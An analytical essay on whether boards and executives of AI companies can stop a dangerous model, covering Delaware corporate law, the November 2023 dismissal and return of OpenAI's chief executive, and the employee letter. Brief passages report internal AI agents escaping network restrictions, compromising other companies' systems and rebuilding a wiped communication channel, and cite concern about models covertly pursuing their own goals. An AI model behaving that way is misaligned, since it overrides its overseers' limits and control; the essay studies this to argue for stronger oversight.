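# Whether AI company boards and executives can stop a dangerous model against commercial pressure

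## Who can order a stop inside an AI company

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build them. Their published safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do before they proceed. These rules only work if somebody inside the company can stop a model. The authority to do so belongs to the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and to the executives, who run the company day to day. A stop decision is a decision by either group to withhold, pause or withdraw an AI system.

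Statutes set out who has the authority to order a stop, but that authority is hard to use because the people who hold it depend on others who would lose money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from ordinary shareholders but left them exposed to everyone else with a stake in the profits. These include "superstakeholders", its term for employee shareholders and the large technology firms that supply both money and computing power. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, similarly argues that even directors with no financial interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss cites one count in which deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI startups in 2023.

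The companies have since taken on very large obligations of their own, and they need to sell products to meet them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that if one company gives up a profitable opportunity for safety's sake, rivals without such scruples will rush to take it. They also doubt that stronger independent directors would solve the problem. They think such directors, who are usually criticized for doing too little, can also do too much and damage both the investors and the mission they are there to protect.

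### Withholding, pausing and withdrawing

Withholding means not releasing a finished model to the public, which first hurts the investors and business partners who were counting on the sales. A pause interrupts or postpones a model's training, testing or internal use. It immediately hurts the company's own researchers and leaves expensive computers idle. Withdrawal takes away a model already in use, so it first hurts customers, who are outside the company and free to complain in public.

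A company that withholds a model from release can still use it internally, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, give reasons to expect that it will. They define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. The most advanced systems exist inside the company first, and their most valuable use is in AI research, where skilled labour is scarcest. A company that automates part of that research can build its next model faster and pull further ahead of its competitors. In 2024 Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code.

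The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public one. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successor. An internal model can also cause harm outside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company, although no customer was using the agents.

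Stix and colleagues expect companies to withhold some models from the public because exclusive use gives them a commercial advantage. Withholding a model is therefore weak evidence that a company gave anything up, and judging whether it did requires knowing what happened inside the company.

### The five steps of a stop decision

Stopping a model takes five steps, and each can fail. A warning arises, it reaches someone with authority, that person decides, engineers carry out the decision, and the decision survives the reaction to it.

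Tests may miss the danger, or staff may see a sign of it without understanding what it means. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. The delay was about two months, even though the company had full access to its own systems.

A warning that somebody does understand still has to reach executives and the board. The person who raises it may fear losing a bonus or a promotion, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to copy Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker can pull to halt the production line without being punished. Executives also choose much of what the board hears, and outside directors who meet a few times a year are unlikely to discover on their own what the executives left out.

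The decision itself depends on who understands the technology. Weiss stresses that outside directors know less than founders do, and where the danger is highly technical, founders may be the better judges despite their stake in the profits. If a founder who stands to gain from a release says the model is too dangerous, an outside director has no obvious reason to argue. The decision is harder when the founder calls the model safe and a less senior person disagrees. Even well-informed people with clear authority may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

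An order to stop then works only if engineers obey it and are able to stop the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish institutional control (people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide) from technical control (the ability to monitor, constrain or halt the system). Technical control can fall short, as it did in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI wiped the message board its agents were using to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

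The last step is the reaction to the stop. Staff can threaten to leave, investors can refuse the next round of funding, a partner can restrict computing power, and customers can go to a rival. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask every company whether its stop would hold if competitors carried on, and they regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". That seems the right standard for any company, since only the last step does the company much harm, and no written procedure can settle it in advance.

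Applying the steps to a particular case means asking who saw the warning, whom it reached, who decided, whether the engineers carried out the decision, and how long the decision lasted.

### Who holds the legal powers

American startups usually incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are, so Delaware law mostly determines who can order a stop. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who manage it. A majority of the directors present at a meeting decides, if there is a quorum. Under the default rules, a board of seven needs four directors for a quorum, so if only four attend, three can order a stop. The board can act without a meeting only if all seven consent, so a chief executive who is also a director can prevent it by refusing.

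The board may also delegate a subject to a committee of directors. In an article on the governance of AI startups, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring a board-level committee on AI safety.

A company's bylaws or a board resolution set its officers' duties, and the statute does not list what a chief executive may do alone. In practice, a chief executive with ordinary authority over products and research can hold back a release or halt a training run without a board vote, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself. The board can reverse the chief executive's order. It can also order a stop over the chief executive's objection and dismiss one who refuses, but it then needs other executives to carry out the stop.

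How safe the directors are in their own seats depends on the legal form of the company.

| Legal form | What the directors must serve | Who can normally replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit without stock | The nonprofit's mission | Its members, or the board itself if the charter so provides |
| Ordinary corporation | The long-term value of the company to its stockholders | Holders of a majority of the voting shares |
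| Public benefit corporation | A balance between stockholders' money, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit | Holders of a majority of the voting shares |
| Subsidiary | Whatever its own legal form requires | The parent company, if it holds most of the voting shares |

Only stockholders, not fellow directors, can remove a director of a corporation with stock, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. They normally need no reason. A charter can limit this power, for instance by giving one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, in which case only that class can remove them without cause. Companies use arrangements like this to let a mission-minded body choose the board. Since October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business, according to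 The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

A nonprofit board that picks its own successors is the hardest kind to remove, because investors have no vote on its members. It still answers to state authorities and needs money.

A subsidiary's board has the weakest position, even with special protection. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a subsidiary board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. They could overrule Unilever on the "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever objected, and in 2022, before the licence expired, it gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter present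 the case as a warning to investors. It also shows a parent using the powers it had kept to undo, within about a year, a kind of stop decision that the subsidiary's directors had a written right to make.

### How much profit directors may give up for safety

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to raise its long-term value for the stockholders. They may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, restates this rule, called the standard of conduct, and distinguishes it from the standard of review, which is how closely a court will look at what the directors did.

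Courts give directors wide discretion. Under the default standard, the business judgment rule, a court leaves alone a decision that directors made in good faith, on an informed basis and without a personal conflict. Carelessness counts against them only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in corporate law means something close to recklessness. Courts apply stricter review when directors sell control of the company, and the strictest when the people deciding stand on both sides of a deal, but an order to hold back a model would normally involve neither.

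To justify a stop, directors need an argument that safety serves the stockholders in the long run, and it only has to be plausible. Weiss gives the example of a startup that would otherwise sell for $100 million and is considering a safety feature. The feature has an even chance of raising the price to $120 million, by heading off lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million. The expected price rises to $105 million, so even a board that cared only about money would approve. Withholding a finished model would cost more, but the reasoning is the same, because a catastrophe would bring lawsuits and regulators and ruin the company's reputation. Directors get into trouble only if they say openly that the stop will make stockholders poorer in the long run and that they are ordering it anyway for humanity's sake.

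The law does not require directors to put the wider economy ahead of their own company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should do what was best for the economy as a whole, since most investors own shares in many companies. The court rejected this argument and held that directors' duty is to maximize the value of their own firm.

Directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to justify safety decisions as profitable. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the three interests in the table above. The law treats them as having met their duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a director conflicted for this purpose.

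*Drakes Landing* suggests how far this protection reaches. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash. Two of its lenders offered a deal that would raise their holding from about 25% of the shares to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half of the shares objected and asked for a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyer had also recommended. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and in July 2026 Cook dismissed the case against them. If directors can dilute their stockholders that heavily and win, they should be able to hold back a model because of a serious safety warning. I would not rely on the case too heavily, though, because it concerned a financing and the plaintiffs conceded a lot. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn,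 2026) also cautions that it is a trial court's ruling on the complaint alone and open to appeal.

The same protection covers a board that weighs the warning and releases the model. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the people whom the model might harm, and those people cannot sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Only stockholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is a $10 billion stake. The statute does require the company to report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, writes that such legal forms widen the freedom to choose but never guarantee the choice.

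Delaware law is stricter about whether a warning reaches the board than about what the board then decides. After a listeria outbreak at an ice cream maker killed three people, the state's supreme court held in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that a board must itself oversee any risk critical to the business. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that the board cannot simply wait for whatever management chooses to report. Many charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but none can excuse a director who knowingly ignored the need for oversight. A board that set up no way of hearing about a dangerous model is therefore probably in more legal trouble than one that heard the warning, weighed it and went ahead.

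## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had not been trying to stop a model, but they had used the strongest power a board has, and their decision was reversed even though no shareholder could remove them. Critics of AI companies have since cited the case as evidence that such boards are weak.

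### A board with no shareholders above it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. All of them signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

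The campaign Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's later operating agreement, under which the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". So OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, did not have to show that holding back a model would be profitable in the long run.

The investors could not replace the directors. A majority of the board could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself, as the article *Non-profit motives* explained that November. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, according to Fortune (2023).

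Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment, as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Altman and Brockman both lost their board seats.

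The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were the smallest possible majority of a six-member board, and they had that majority only because several other directors had recently left. Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until those departures, because most of the board had been friendly with Altman. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that the board once had nine members and that Altman let three of his allies leave without replacing them.

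### The directors' reasons

The fullest evidence comes from the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, also called *Musk v. OpenAI*, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competing AI company, had sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk wanted Altman out of the company, and his lawyers chose their questions with that aim.

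Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

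Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had been complaining for some time. In a September 2022 document, which she apparently shared with Altman, she described constant panic and shifting priorities. She also wrote that Altman did not mind how OpenAI reached its $100 million revenue goal as long as it did. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her. She also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, but Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

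Toner and McCauley, who did not work at the company, complained mainly that they could not oversee it. Toner said on a May 2024 podcast, covered by Fortune (2024), that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released it without telling the directors. The directors were also surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. They had come to doubt what Altman told them, and McCauley said in her deposition, which Piedmont Exedra reported, that the nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

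The conflict escalated in October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that praised the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, more than OpenAI's own. According to a later investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Mowshowitz, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had not said so. Toner said some directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal by then. Sutskever had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, because he thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article.

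Toner told the court that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, as Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports. A pattern is harder to prove than one flagrant act, and much of the evidence was second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he had passed on Murati's account of what two other executives, Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, had said, and that he had not asked either of them about it. In the memo he suggested other people the directors could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people involved. This does not make the accusations false, and Murati later confirmed some of them under oath, but it left the directors badly placed to defend their decision in detail when questioned.

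### What Altman told the board about safety reviews

Some of the complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed new models and features before release. The board of directors was a separate body and relied on Altman to tell it what the committee had decided.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the test. A 2026 article on the trial, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, lists the India test among the red flags that led to the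 dismissal.

Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from the committee's review. Hagey's account identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that the company's head lawyer denied saying this. It is less clear whether the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyers maintained that Altman released it without one, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever, he did not know, and what he knew of the affair had come from Murati.

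David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, was asked to assume that Musk's version was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because a committee's review protects nobody if the chief executive can misreport its result to the only people who can overrule him. The review was also fairly rough in those years. According to Lopatto, Toner said in her deposition that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and that building models is more like alchemy than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test for safety.

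### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November the directors announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive, said they had the utmost confidence in her and predicted a seamless transition. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news a minute before the public. Brockman, whom the directors had expected to stay and report to Murati, resigned within hours. Three other staff members also resigned, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

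By Saturday the directors were negotiating their own departure. According to press reports collected in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), they agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, then wavered past a 5 p.m. deadline. Within a day of the announcement, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety.

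That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who help run Anthropic. He recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's principles, because in 2019 the company had said it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race that put safety at risk. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed this and said she had not arranged the call, the Marketing AI Institute reported.

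On Sunday Altman and Brockman were back at the company's headquarters, where Murati and other executives pressed the directors to reinstate both men and resign. The directors instead said in a statement that they stood by their decision, and they replaced Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming service Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She wrote that things looked "directionally very bad", that she hoped Nadella could undo the decision, and that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman.

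By Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later told the court that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had the votes to keep Altman out after Sutskever changed his mind. But they gave way, and on 21 November the board decided to rehire both men. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

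### What the directors had not prepared

The directors had not prepared an explanation that they were willing to give. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Mowshowitz thinks the directors kept quiet mainly to protect Murati, since revealing their evidence would have revealed where it came from. He also says, relying on Hagey, that when the directors asked Murati to take over, they had not told even her why they had dismissed Altman. In the early hours of Monday, she told Altman that they had explained all their reasons to her, but by then she was on his side.

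The directors had chosen Murati as interim chief executive but did not have her firm support. Toner testified that Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while Toner thought Murati's own support would have made it legitimate. In Toner's words, Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner also faulted her for not telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. Murati ultimately opposed Toner, which may have coloured Toner's account. Murati says that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that her complaints had only ever been about management. The directors could have found out where she stood by asking her beforehand whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff.

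The directors also misjudged the employees, whom Sutskever had expected not to feel strongly either way. He blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience in board matters and said he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley during 2023. Directors who seldom talk to a company's chief scientist are unlikely to know how its engineers would react to losing its founder.

The board kept its plan secret because Toner, like Sutskever, believed that Altman would do everything he could to undermine the board if he learned of it. Telling Microsoft, the other executives or the staff risked warning him. But the board could have written a proper explanation and talked honestly with Murati, who already knew about the complaints, without alerting anyone.

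### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman has denied being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court in May 2026. When Musk's lawyer told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He has said that he owned the Startup Fund only temporarily, for tax reasons, and did not profit from it. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

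In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had the power to dismiss Altman and had described its reasons accurately in its public statement. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or hearing Altman's side. The directors had believed the dismissal would ease management problems, the firm concluded, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

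OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the law firm weighed the evidence. The committee also answered to a board that existed because of Altman's return. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the committee and named two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner had similarly told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the issue was trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. This is consistent with the evidence about GPT-4 and the safety committee, because the directors objected that Altman had given them false or incomplete accounts of safety reviews and did not claim that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release.

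The same evidence counts against a story, widely circulated at the time, that implied the dismissal was an attempt to halt dangerous research. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery reportedly involved a project called Q*, and the sources called the letter one factor among several. Reuters had not seen the letter. It may have existed, but the later accounts make it unlikely to have been a cause. Sutskever was the chief scientist, so a breakthrough would have fallen within his own field, yet the case he described under oath was about lying and mismanagement. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

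### Whether a board stopping a model would fare better

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord said afterwards (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in a letter to California's attorney general that the directors seemed to have lost their seats for trying to do their basic job, and that the nonprofit was therefore subordinate to the business it was supposed to control. If Ord and Public Citizen are right, a board's legal power has little effect once employees and investors oppose it. Directors who tried to stop a profitable model would face opposition from much the same groups.

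Mowshowitz thinks the directors were right to dismiss Altman but did it badly, and that OpenAI could have moved on under someone else. In his view, Altman won because his opponents made mistakes, though he had made plenty himself. The events of that weekend partly support this. Murati was the directors' main source and their chosen successor to Altman, but they lost her backing within two days. If they had kept it and explained the dismissal well on the Friday, enough of the other executives might have stayed to run the company.

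Even so, preparation could have helped only to a limited extent, because Altman was willing to take the staff elsewhere and Microsoft was willing to hire them. No memo, however well sourced, would have removed that option. At most, Mowshowitz is right that a better-prepared board would have had a chance, while this board had very little chance.

Stopping a model is also less demanding for staff and directors than dismissing a founder. Staff would keep their jobs and their chief executive, and if the release were only delayed, they would also keep most of the value of their shares. Directors could point to a specific danger, such as a test in which the model helped with a weapon, instead of defending a judgement of someone's character based on dozens of small incidents. In 2023 OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. Some of them had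 joined the company for its mission, and they might have accepted a sacrifice if they had known what it was meant to prevent.

The chief executive would still be in office, however, and might oppose the stop. He could dispute the test results, which would be easy if testing is as close to alchemy as Toner says. He could also carry out the order slowly or quietly ignore it. The board's last resort would be to dismiss him, but in November 2023 OpenAI's chief executive returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. An unwilling chief executive has reason to obey the board because it can replace him, but he has less reason if he knows the staff would leave with him.

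How long directors hold out also depends on what they think is at stake. OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be contrary to the mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she later explained that she was answering intimidation by a company lawyer. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that those of November 2023 were definitely not among them. Directors who believed that a model could kill large numbers of people might well have let the company fail. But that would have stopped the model only if its builders did not rebuild it elsewhere, and in 2023 nearly all of them were ready to move together to Microsoft, where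 the board would have had no authority over them.

A board also has to know about a model before it can stop it, and the evidence on this from OpenAI is more discouraging than the dismissal itself. Directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, too late to delay it, and nobody asked them about the test in India. Their secure seats and the agreements their investors had signed did not help in either case.

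## The employee letter of November 2023

On Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI employees threatened to resign in an open letter. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the full text. The signatories demanded that all the current directors resign, and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman. Otherwise, they would join the two men at a new Microsoft subsidiary. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs there for all of OpenAI's staff.

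The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign", and two sentences later that they would do so "imminently" unless the board complied. The word "may" meant that someone who did not want to work at Microsoft could sign and still feel free to stay.

The employees accused the directors of lacking "the competence to oversee OpenAI" and of negotiating in bad faith. They complained that the directors had replaced Murati within two days, and they blamed the whole board for Toner's remark about the company's destruction. Their most specific complaint was that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They did not argue that Altman had been honest with the board or mention any particular model.

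Most employees could have learned of these negotiations only from the executives who took part in them. Fortune (2023) also reported its writer's understanding that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. If so, managers and investors helped produce the letter that nearly all the staff signed.

### The count and Sutskever's signature

When the letter became public on Monday morning, the journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 signatures, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, then said about 650 had signed, and Will Depue later said 730, The Decoder (2023) reported. The best-sourced final number comes from a Financial Times report, republished as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). People with direct knowledge told the newspaper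 that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), so the exact figure may be slightly off.

Murati, Lightcap and the co-founder John Schulman signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors the signatories told to resign. He posted that morning, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The Financial Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, he testified in 2026 that he had deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and did not at first know about the staff revolt. Both accounts can be true if colleagues spoke to him in person or reached him late.

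Sutskever says he signed the letter to save the company. In his 2025 deposition, he denied having been worried about losing his own equity, though his lawyer told him not to reveal what it was worth. Lightcap's text messages from the week of the letter imply that Sutskever's vested stake (the part he had already earned) was worth about $4 billion. Siegler discusses these messages in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*.

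### Loyalty, the mission and fear of collapse

Some employees admired Altman. Voss (2023), an engineer who had joined in 2019 to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that Altman and Brockman "have earned my trust, over and over and over again". In an email that weekend, which GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. The email suggests that many people were ready to leave before anyone asked them to sign a letter.

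The employees also accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. Such an accusation is easy to make, but some staff certainly cared about the mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had drawn them to it, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Concern for the mission could therefore lead people to oppose Altman as well as to support him.

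The fear that the company would collapse was better founded. By Monday more than 100 of OpenAI's customers had contacted its rival Anthropic, according to press reports that The Decoder cited, and an investor told the Financial Times that competitors were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. The letter gave customers who were nervous about the missing chief executive far more reason to leave, because the engineers were now saying they would go too.

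The board's silence strengthened all these motives, because it gave employees who trusted Altman no reason to stop trusting him and left those who doubted him with no evidence to show their colleagues.

### The share sale

Many employees were also about to receive large sums of money. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was arranging a tender offer, a sale in which investors buy shares from employees of a private company. OpenAI's employees held rights to a share of future profits rather than ordinary shares, but they could sell those rights in much the same way. The offer valued the company at about $86 billion, more than triple the valuation in a similar sale around April 2023, which was $27 billion according to The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer*.

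OpenAI's share sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that, by the next day, three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected the sale to happen or thought the price would fall. Altman's return allowed it to go ahead at the same price, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2023). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale closed in February 2024, later than planned but still at an $86 billion valuation.

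Lightcap estimated that week that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity, excluding Sutskever's, would take $25 billion. Microsoft and other investors had claims on much of the profit, so this figure makes more sense as the staff's share at the new price, about 29% of $86 billion, than as roughly the value of the whole company at an older price, which is how Siegler reads it. Divided among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, although founders and early employees presumably held far more than a typical engineer.

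The tender offer would have turned only a small part of this into cash. Best of AI, an automated news-summary site, reports a limit of $1 billion for the whole sale. But the sale also set the price of the equity the employees kept.

### One employee's choice

A hypothetical OpenAI engineer has equity worth $2 million at the $27 billion valuation. That is about the size of a standard four-year grant at the company, according to *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of Business Insider reporting. Half of her equity has vested, and she hopes to sell $500,000 worth. If the company's value rises from $27 billion to $86 billion, the value of her equity rises in proportion, ignoring later share issues and the cap on profits.

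| Outcome | Value of all her equity | Amount she can sell now |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead at $86 billion | $6.4 million | $500,000 |
| Altman stays away, the sale lapses and the company survives at $27 billion | $2 million | Nothing |
| Most of the staff leave | Close to zero | Nothing |

The middle row is a guess, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for OpenAI without Altman. But the gap between the first two rows is $4.4 million. If her signature raised the chance of the better outcome by one percentage point, it would be worth $44,000 to her, nearly two months' pay at the $300,000 base salary that Sohail gives as typical.

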